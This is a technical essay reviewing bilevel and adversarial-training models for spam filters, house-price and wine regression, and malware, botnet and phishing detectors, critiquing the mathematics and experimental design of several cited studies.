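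The multipliers lead to the same conclusion. If p is the spam probability of a changed spam message, condition 3 holds whenever condition 2 does, with

β = β̂ (λ + (1 − p)/p)

Since λ can be any number that isn't negative, condition 3 puts no further restriction on the weights or the messages.

Pessimism matters when the learner's loss depends on something that the adversary ignores, as with the earlier spammer who cares only about getting through. As another example, suppose the second feature in the table of jumping replies measures how much money an email asks for, relative to the average, and the learner adds this amount to its loss. The spammer still cares only about the score. With weights (1, 0), every value of the second feature from −1 to 1 is equally good for the spammer, and the learner's total loss is −0.69 in the best case and 1.31 in the worst. If the second weight is slightly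 positive, the spammer chooses −1 and the loss is just above −0.69. A pessimistic learner can always reduce its loss by moving this weight closer to 0, but at 0 its worst-case loss jumps to 1.31, so its problem has no exact solution. An optimistic learner would choose 0.

### Exact solutions lie on the decision boundary

The cosine limit causes a more serious problem for the text model. For a single spam message x with spam probability p, condition 2 is

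p·w + β̂∇g(x) = 0

Taking the dot product of both sides with x gives

p(w·x) + β̂(∇g(x)·x) = 0

The term ∇g(x)·x measures how g(x) changes as the message vector x gets longer without changing direction. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so this term is 0. Since p is positive, w·x must be 0.

Every exact solution therefore puts every changed message on the decision boundary, where its spam probability is one half and the learner's loss on it is 0.69. The same holds for any legitimate messages that the adversary controls. If the filter has an intercept, each changed message's score equals the intercept instead of 0. The version that Benfield and colleagues programmed also penalises large weights, but this penalty doesn't depend on the messages, so the result is the same.

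Condition 2 also restricts the weights. Unless they are all 0, each changed message must lie on the edge of its cone, and the angle φ between w and the starting point must satisfy sin φ = δ. In the running example with δ = 0.9, the weights must be proportional to (0.44, 0.90) or (0.44, −0.90). At the threshold of 0.999, the filter's weights must be at an angle of 87.4° to every spam message that the adversary starts from. If the adversary controls ten spam messages, all ten need the same angle regardless of their content, and nothing about spam suggests that a good filter would have this property.

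The theorem can't justify these solutions, because a slight change in the weights leaves the adversary without a best reply. The adversary keeps shrinking its message if w tilts towards the starting point, and keeps lengthening it if w tilts away. The continuity assumption therefore fails at every exact solution with nonzero weights. It also fails when all the weights are 0, because almost any small change to them also leaves the adversary without a best reply.

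A standard existence result doesn't apply either, because the cone is unbounded. The version in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* requires the set of allowed choices to be closed and bounded, and the set of best replies to satisfy a similar continuity condition.

The filters in the experiments may still be useful. The algorithm can stop because it stagnates, so the weights it returns don't have to satisfy the conditions exactly. But the theorem gives no reason why such weights would be good, and the result may depend on where the algorithm starts and when it stops.

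In the house-price model, the adversary's loss is (w·x − z)², and the same calculation gives (w·x − z)(w·x) = 0. The owner's claim therefore leads to a valuation of either the target z or 0.

### Limits and predictors that avoid the problem

These results apply to a filter with a linear score when the cosine limit is the only limit on the adversary. The general model allows any smooth predictor, loss and limit, and the algebra above doesn't show a flaw in that model.

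Fixing the message's length or adding a small movement budget gives the adversary a best reply. The extra limit also adds a term to condition 2 whose dot product with x isn't zero, so the changed message no longer has to lie on the boundary.

When a best reply is guaranteed, the linear text model doesn't need the four conditions. The adversary's best change to each message is also the worst one for the learner, so the learner can minimise its loss under the worst allowed change to each message. For any fixed message, the logistic loss is convex in w, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. The problem is therefore convex in w, even if the set of allowed messages isn't convex. When the length is fixed, the learner can substitute the earlier formula for the lowest possible score directly into its loss.

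Another remedy is to change the predictor so that it divides each message by its length before scoring it. The score then depends only on the message's direction, as the cosine limit does, so changing the message's length affects neither. The adversary has many best replies of different lengths, but they all have the same score.

A neural network is less predictable. With a cosine limit alone, condition 2 requires that slightly lengthening the message leave the adversary's loss unchanged, which can happen away from the decision boundary. But the adversary may still have no best reply unless its choices are bounded. The learner's problem is also generally not convex, so finding the global optimum is hard.

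### Tiny errors in the adversary's constraints

Numerical solvers usually accept points that slightly violate a nonlinear constraint. This often does little harm in ordinary optimisation, but Beck, Bienstock and colleagues (2023), in *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem*, constructed a bilevel program in which such small violations can make the answer completely wrong.

In the example, the leader chooses two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the follower replies with several numbers, two of which affect the leader. The follower's incentive to choose those two in a particular way is multiplied by another variable, t. A chain of constraints, each involving a square, forces t to be positive but allows it to be extremely small. With five such constraints, t is about 0.0000000002. A solver that accepts errors of 0.00000001 can set t to 0, which removes the incentive and leaves the follower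 indifferent between replies that affect the leader very differently.

Suppose the leader can choose each number between 1 and 100 and wants the highest possible payoff.

| Calculation | Leader's choice | Payoff the solver reports | Payoff from the follower's exact reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1, 100) | 99 | 99 |
| With the small error, optimistic | (100, 100) | 200 | 0 |
| With the small error, pessimistic | (1, 1) | −2 | 0 |

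Widening the leader's range can make the mistake arbitrarily large without increasing the solver's error. The example is small, with 8 variables and 16 constraints for the follower. The follower's objective is non-convex, but its feasible set is convex and it has exactly one best reply to each of the leader's choices. Beck and colleagues prove that when both levels are linear and the solver's accuracy meets certain conditions, an almost feasible solution is close to a feasible one. They leave open whether a convex lower level could cause the same trouble.

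Combining a similarity limit with a neural network requires caution because the adversary's problem is then usually non-convex. Beck and colleagues recommend checking solutions afterwards. For a spam filter, one could fix the learner's weights, solve the adversary's problem again with a stricter tolerance and from several starting points, and check whether the learner's loss changes.

The text model is also sensitive to small errors at its exact solutions. The changed messages lie on the edge of the cone, so even a tiny breach of the limit allows some messages with negative scores, and lengthening those messages lowers their scores without bound. In practice the score would fall slowly. With δ = 0.9, weights of length 1 and an error of 0.00000001, a message would need a length of about 44 million before its score fell to −1.

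### Newer pessimistic solvers

Several recent methods solve pessimistic problems without the four conditions. *AdaProx* (Guan, Sow and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the constraints and adjusts both the relaxation and the required accuracy as it runs. Guan, Sow and colleagues prove how fast it approaches a point that nearly satisfies the first-order conditions for their reformulated problem.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, object that this kind of method needs second derivatives and must solve another problem within each iteration. Their alternative, SiPBA, extends *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025). It replaces φₚ with a smooth approximation in which the adversary may choose an imperfect reply but is penalised for falling short of the best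 one. Each iteration takes one gradient step for the learner and one for each of the variables that represent the adversary's reply. The 2026 paper adds a version that uses random samples of the data, which suits large datasets.

A smooth approximation can hide a jump in the learner's loss. Stein and Zemkoho illustrate this with a leader who picks x between −1 and 1 to minimise x² − y², and a follower who picks y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower picks y = 1 whenever x is positive, so the leader's loss approaches −1 as x falls towards 0. At x = 0 the follower is indifferent, and a pessimistic leader expects y = 0, which gives a loss of 0. A solver that returns x = 0 has found the optimistic solution instead.

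Stein and Zemkoho propose an exact reformulation. Finding which of the adversary's best replies is worst for the learner is a maximisation problem inside the learner's minimisation problem. Under suitable convexity assumptions, the maximum equals the minimum of a related problem, called the dual. The learner can then minimise over all the variables at once, without value functions or conditions like the fourth one above. This method found the known solution to all six small test problems, while two older reformulations succeeded on four and three. If the original problem has no solution, the new one has none either.

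In the August 2026 version, Stein and Zemkoho also presented what they called the first sufficient conditions for a local optimum of a pessimistic problem. These relied on a standard second-order test, which checks whether the objective curves upwards in every relevant direction. In the September version, they prove that the test fails at every point that satisfies the first-order conditions, so they recommend first-order methods over curvature-based ones unless the reformulation is modified further.

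Neither SiPBA's theory nor Stein and Zemkoho's covers the Southampton models as they stand. Both require the learner's loss to be concave in the adversary's data, meaning that it curves downwards or is straight, but the logistic and squared losses curve upwards as the score changes. Cao and colleagues nevertheless test on spam classification and report that the pessimistic version performs better than the optimistic one. If both players' losses depended only on the score, as in the text model, the exact solutions of the two versions would be the same, and any difference in performance would have to come from how the solvers work.

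## Whether limiting the adversary trains better models

No theorem guarantees that limiting the adversary produces a better filter, so the case for limits depends on experiments. In their 2025 classification paper, Benfield and colleagues tested the constrained model on two collections of text sorted by date. They trained each filter on the earliest 2,000 items and tested it year by year on the later ones, expecting spammers and fake reviewers to have changed their methods by then.

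The first collection contains 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006. The second contains about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories, and the tests cover the years up to 2012. The filters for both used the 512-number BERT vectors described earlier.

Real spammers wrote the later messages, so this is a better test than one with simulated attacks. But it doesn't isolate the spammers' reaction to filters, because ordinary mail also changes over the years and spammers move on to new products. The plain logistic regression filter got worse over time on the emails but not on the reviews. Benfield and colleagues suggest that fake reviewers may have changed their strategy less.

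### The P4 score

The usual F1 score, a version of the F-measure, can reward a useless filter. If most of the test messages are spam, a filter that labels everything spam gets a high F1 score. Benfield and colleagues therefore use a different score:

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN))

TP is the number of spam messages that the filter blocks, and FN is the number that it lets through. TN is the number of legitimate messages that it lets through, and FP is the number that it blocks. P4 is high only if the filter does well on both kinds of message.

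Suppose a test set has 80 spam messages and 20 legitimate ones.

| Filter | Spam blocked | Legitimate mail let through | F1 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything spam | 80 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Is right about 80% of each kind | 64 | 16 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

For the second filter, P4 is 4 × 64 × 16 divided by (4 × 64 × 16 + 80 × 20), or 4,096/5,696. The useless filter scores slightly higher on F1, but the second filter scores clearly higher on P4.

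P4 still depends on the mix of messages. Spam made up between 20.7% and 39.4% of the emails in each test year. A filter that correctly classifies 80% of spam and 80% of legitimate emails would score 0.72 in the year with the least spam and 0.79 in the year with the most. So a change in P4 from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean the filter has become better or worse, but filters tested on the same year's mail face the same mix.

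### Four filters compared

Benfield and colleagues compared the plain filter with three filters trained against an adversary. One uses Brückner and Scheffer's movement penalty, another uses the unrestricted adversary from 2024, and the third uses the similarity threshold.

| Adversary in training | Emails | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised | Better than the plain filter in many years, but generally worse than the other two, except in 2006 | Seldom better than the plain filter |
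| Unrestricted | Better than the plain filter in every year | Better than the plain filter in every year |
| Constrained | Better than the plain filter in every year | The best of the four |

The constrained filter's advantage over the unrestricted one was small. Benfield and colleagues describe it as "some improvement" and put more weight on consistency.

They suggest that the penalised filter did badly on reviews because it measures movement by Euclidean distance, which may not suit BERT vectors. This would explain the result only if the vectors vary a lot in length, since the two measures put changes in the same order when all vectors have the same length. The solution methods also differ, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the poor result.

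The comparison with the unrestricted filter has a similar problem. Benfield and colleagues' 2024 adversary generates new messages from word frequencies, whereas the constrained adversary edits the vectors of existing messages. If the 2025 comparison used the 2024 model as published, the two filters differ in more than the constraint. Training the same model with and without the threshold would be a cleaner test.

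### Picking the best setting for each year

Benfield and colleagues plotted the best result for each test year from the grid search described earlier, which covered 12 combinations of the threshold δ and the number m of messages the adversary controls. An email provider couldn't select its setting this way, because it has to choose one before next year's mail arrives.

Picking the best setting after seeing the results can make a method look better than it is. Suppose the adversary made no real difference, and each of the 12 settings had an even chance of beating the plain filter in any given year. If the results were independent, there would be a 99.98% chance that at least one setting beat the plain filter in a given year, and a 99.8% chance that the best setting won in all eight email test years. The real probability is lower because the filters share most of their training data, so their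 results aren't independent. But a win in every year is still weak evidence when the winning setting can change from year to year.

The researchers could have avoided this by choosing a setting using the first year after the training period, then reporting how that one setting did in all the later years.

### The threshold and the number of changed messages

Benfield and colleagues also tested individual settings from 100 starting points each and measured how far each setting's P4 scores were from the plain filter's.

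| Messages changed (m) | Threshold (δ) | Deviation from the plain filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.0068 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.0147 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.0211 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0214 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.0203 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.0196 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.0137 |

The deviation is a Euclidean norm, which combines the differences from several years into one number. If it covers the eight email test years, a deviation of 0.0203 means a typical difference of about 0.007 per year, and 0.0137 means about 0.005. In that case, the median constrained filter scored within about one percentage point of the plain filter in a typical year. The deviation doesn't show whether the constrained filter was better or worse.

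The setting with m = 2 and δ = 0.999 appears twice, with deviations of 0.0147 and 0.0137. If this gap of 0.001 comes from different random starting points, the smaller difference between thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 may also be due to chance. The lower deviation at 0.999 is harder to attribute to chance.

The threshold of 0.9 consistently had the lowest median score. Benfield and colleagues conclude that the adversary's data had become too detached from reality. But stricter thresholds would score higher even if training against this adversary only did harm, because they keep its messages close to real training messages, so the filter learns from almost the same data as the plain one. The median filter at 0.999 would have to beat the plain filter to show that a limited adversary is useful, and their scores are so close that any advantage must be small.

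Letting the adversary change more messages had mixed effects. The filter did best with 10 changed messages in 2001 and 2006, but did better with fewer in 2002 and 2003. Benfield and colleagues explain that an adversary with more messages has more influence on training, which can improve the filter or make it too pessimistic.

The adversary's influence depends on how the losses are combined, which the paper's main text and appendix describe differently. The main text adds up the losses on all messages, so two changed messages among 2,000 account for only a thousandth of the terms. The appendix averages the losses on changed and fixed messages separately, then adds the two averages. Two changed messages then count as much as the other 1,998 together, and increasing m doesn't increase the adversary's total weight.

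If the experiments used the averaged version, it is surprising that the filters stayed so close to the plain one. In the search over the 12 settings, the algorithm started from the plain filter's weights, so it may have stayed close to them because it stopped early.

### More consistent results

The paper's strongest result is that the range between the 5th and 95th percentile scores was much narrower for the constrained filter than for the unrestricted one. Benfield and colleagues trained each filter from 100 random starting points, with m = 2 and δ = 0.999 for the constrained one.

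This matters to a provider who can't test filters on future mail. Suppose one method produces filters that score anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, and another produces filters that always score between 0.80 and 0.82. The first method can produce a better filter, but the provider can't tell which of its filters will score 0.90 next year.

Consistency alone doesn't show that the adversary in the model is realistic. Ordinary logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so its result barely depends on the starting point. A model that stays close to logistic regression will be consistent for the same reason. For this comparison, Benfield and colleagues used their strictest threshold and only two changed messages, so this setting is one of the closest to the plain filter. The results vary less at δ = 0.999 than at 0.9, which supports their claim that the threshold makes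 the results more stable, but closeness to logistic regression could also explain the difference.

### Wine scores and house prices

Benfield and colleagues tested their regression model on 4,898 wines, each with 11 measurements and a quality score, and on the 414 property records mentioned earlier. Neither dataset contains known lies, so they simulated producers who lie about a wine's chemistry and sellers who lie about a house.

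The researchers trained on 80% of the records and altered 10% of the remaining ones. Each simulated liar's target was a prediction two standard deviations above the true value, and its similarity threshold was drawn at random between 0.8 and 1. They compared their model with ordinary linear regression and with a regression version of Brückner and Scheffer's model by mean squared error on the test records.

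The lowest error came at δ = 0.95 in both cases, with one altered training record for wine and two for houses. For houses, the error was about as low with 13 to 23 altered records. Benfield and colleagues conclude that the adversary needs some freedom and influence, but not too much.

The results for houses come from a small test set of about 83 records, a fifth of the 414, of which about eight (10%) were altered. Altering a different eight could easily change which setting looks best. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings by comparing errors on the same test records, which favours their model for the reason described above.

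This paper's main text averages the losses on the altered and fixed records separately, so when m = 1, the single altered wine has as much weight as the other 3,900 or so training records combined. The outcome may depend heavily on which wine is altered.

A more basic problem is that the researchers calculated the simulated lies against an initial set of weights, then used the same lies to test every model. In the game, the adversary instead responds to the final model.

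For example, suppose an owner can get away with taking 1 km off the distance to the station or adding 10 square metres to the floor area, but not both. Two surveyors' models value these lies differently, in thousands of pounds:

| Model | Gain from the lie about distance | Gain from the lie about area |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | 20 |
| Retrained | 10 | 40 |

Against the initial model, the owner lies about distance. If the test reuses that lie on the retrained model, the overvaluation falls from 30 to 10, and the new model looks much safer. But an owner who could see the new model would lie about area and gain 40. A fair test has to calculate new lies for each model.

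The lies in the test data also obey a cosine similarity limit, the same kind the constrained model uses in training. Brückner and Scheffer's model is trained against an adversary with a different kind of limit, so the test may favour the constrained model. The test can't show whether real sellers' lies obey such a limit.

The random thresholds may not have restricted the liars, because an owner can usually hit the target exactly by rescaling the whole record, whatever the threshold. In that case, the thresholds would have affected which lie the solver found, but not how much the initial model overvalued the record.

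### Which features the adversary changed

An advantage of the regression model is that people can inspect the adversary's changes, because it edits real features such as a wine's alcohol content. For each feature, Benfield and colleagues calculated the average distance between the original and altered values. In the wine data, the adversary changed residual sugar most, followed by pH and sulphur dioxide, and hardly changed chlorides. In the house data, it changed the transaction date and longitude least.

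They suggest closer checks on features that changed little, because a small lie about them seems enough to fool the model. But the feature's weight may explain the small change, as it may explain the large change in distance to the station. If the model gave longitude a weight of 0, the seller would gain nothing by lying about it, yet ranking features by how little they changed would make longitude the most vulnerable. A better measure for a linear model is how far each feature alone would have to move to raise the prediction by a fixed amount.

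The sizes of the changes are also odd. The paper says that all features lie between 0 and 1, so no feature can change by more than 1 if it stays in that range. But the axes of the charts go up to 500 for wine and 25 for houses. Either the adversary claimed values far outside that range, which a cosine limit permits, or the charts use other units.

### Training on realistic attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues provide better evidence on realism from their experiments on text, botnet traffic and malware. Training on unrealistic attacks gave partial protection for text, full protection for botnets and almost none for malware. Other results from the study help explain which kinds of realism matter.

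For text, they also tested the models on a synonym attack that they hadn't used in training. The table shows the share of altered texts that each model classified correctly.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on another synonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

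Training on realistic attacks therefore helped even when the test attack was different, though both replace words with synonyms. The misspellings covered a narrower range of changes. For positive film reviews, the synonym attack's outputs were 72% more spread out in the model's internal representation than the misspellings, by the researchers' measure.

Whether an attack counts as realistic depends on who or what is checking it. A spelling and grammar checker filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.3% of the successful synonym attacks. Dyrmishi later concluded from the survey of 378 people, however, that human readers would detect existing text attacks.

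The botnet results clearly show that the attacks used for training don't have to be possible in practice. None of the unrealistic attacks obeyed the rules of network traffic, but training on them stopped every realistic attack in all three datasets. It also reduced performance on unaltered traffic less than training on realistic attacks did. In one dataset, a standard score for separating botnet traffic from normal traffic (50 is no better than guessing, 100 is perfect) fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after training on unrealistic attacks, and to 71.9 after training on realistic ones.

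Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use. The unrealistic attack also changed many other features in impossible ways, but those changes were small, and the model still learned to resist the large change to the port 443 feature.

For malware, the researchers trained one model on each of two versions of the same attack on the detector's features, one with rules about which values are possible and one without. They then tested both models on altered programs that still ran.

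| Attack used in training | Altered examples that obeyed the rules | Realistic attacks classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.3% |
| Search without rules | 2% | 75.4% |
| The same search with rules | 100% | 75.8% |
| Changes to real program files | 100% | 95.2% |

Adding the rules made the examples valid, but training on them still wasn't useful. One explanation is that both searches changed only a small group of features and barely moved the data. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the size of each change with the distance to the nearest harmless file that the model classified correctly. On average, the realistic attack moved files about 42 times that distance, while both searches moved them about 1–2% of it. A tight limit on movement would therefore have excluded the realistic attacks.

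The last row has an advantage because its training and test attacks were the same. Its 95.2% might be lower against a different attack on real program files. The comparison between the two searches doesn't have this problem, since neither matched the test attack.

Defenders also use unrealistic attacks because they are faster. Creating one altered program took about 45 seconds on average, compared with 0.002 seconds for the fastest attack on features. The realistic botnet and text attacks were only about 4 to 8 times slower than the unrealistic ones.

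### Later studies

More recent work on malware also found that protection often fails to carry over from one kind of attack to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), a study of detectors that adapt as malware changes, compared two attacks. One makes small changes to every pixel in the detector's input, within a set budget. The other makes a few changes to the program while preserving its structure. Training against the program attack gave no protection against the pixel attack, and training against the pixel attack didn't consistently help against the program attack. Raising the pixel budget from 2/255 to 8/255 didn't reliably help either; a better value for a limit can't solve the problem if the limit allows the wrong kind of change.

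Results for tabular data are more mixed. *TabularBench* (2024) tested models on attacks that ignored the rules relating features to one another and on attacks that obeyed them. Among models with ordinary training, resistance to one kind of attack was unrelated to resistance to the other. A defender who tests only with attacks that ignore the rules could therefore choose the wrong model. Training against attacks, with artificial records added to the data, usually improved resistance to rule-obeying attacks. The original models did better in only 4 of 20 comparisons.

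But training a model against attacks that obey the rules doesn't always work. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) examined large models that predict from a table of examples supplied with each request. Adjusting the models' weights to resist such attacks was sometimes no better than skipping this training, especially when the attack used in training was weak. Altering the supplied examples instead worked better, and neither method changed accuracy on unaltered data much.

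The variety of attacks may matter as well as their realism. *REPLICANT* (2026) trains an attacker to learn a general strategy for evading malware detectors, and collects the varied attacks it tries. Training on this collection protected detectors against an unfamiliar attack better than training on attacks optimised for one program at a time. Adversarial training lowered the detectors' scores in the first test month, but training on the varied attacks slightly improved how well most detectors coped with later malware. Similarly, in the 2024 experiments of Benfield and colleagues, an unrestricted adversary made results worse in the early years and better later.

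In a bilevel model, a single best reply for each message gives the learner little variety. Setting different limits for different simulated adversaries could add more. Benfield and colleagues did this in their regression tests but not in training.

### How real attackers behave

All these models assume that the adversary can find a very good reply to the filter. Researchers usually calculate this reply from the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change lowers the score fastest. An attacker would need access to the model, or a good copy of it, to do the same.

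In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked instead at attacks in practice. Their evidence includes the entries to a 2021 competition on evading phishing detectors and 100 phishing web pages that they describe as evasive. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify a real attacker who used gradients.

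*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the same point to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients and aren't meant to query it. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any knowledge of the model, and resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit.

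This evidence could miss attackers who use gradients, because a phishing page doesn't show how its creator designed it. An attacker can also find a good reply without gradients, for instance by sending many versions of an email to a test account and keeping the ones that arrive. The bilevel model requires the adversary's final message to be realistic, whatever method produced it. The assumption is weakest where attackers get no feedback, since they then have little chance of finding the best reply.

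*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* used 451,000 real phishing sites to test detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of known brands. Some of the detectors were accurate on carefully selected test data but did much worse on the real sites. Attackers evaded the detectors by interfering with steps in the detection process, imitating harmless logos, or removing the logo from the page.

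Whether a limit allows this last trick depends on how it measures change. Suppose a logo covers 1% of a screenshot. An attacker who may change up to 2% of the pixels by any amount can remove the logo. An attacker who may change every pixel, but only by up to 8/255 of its range, cannot remove it unless the logo is almost the same colour as the background. Training a detector only against the second attacker would prepare it for faint changes across the whole page, but not for a missing logo.
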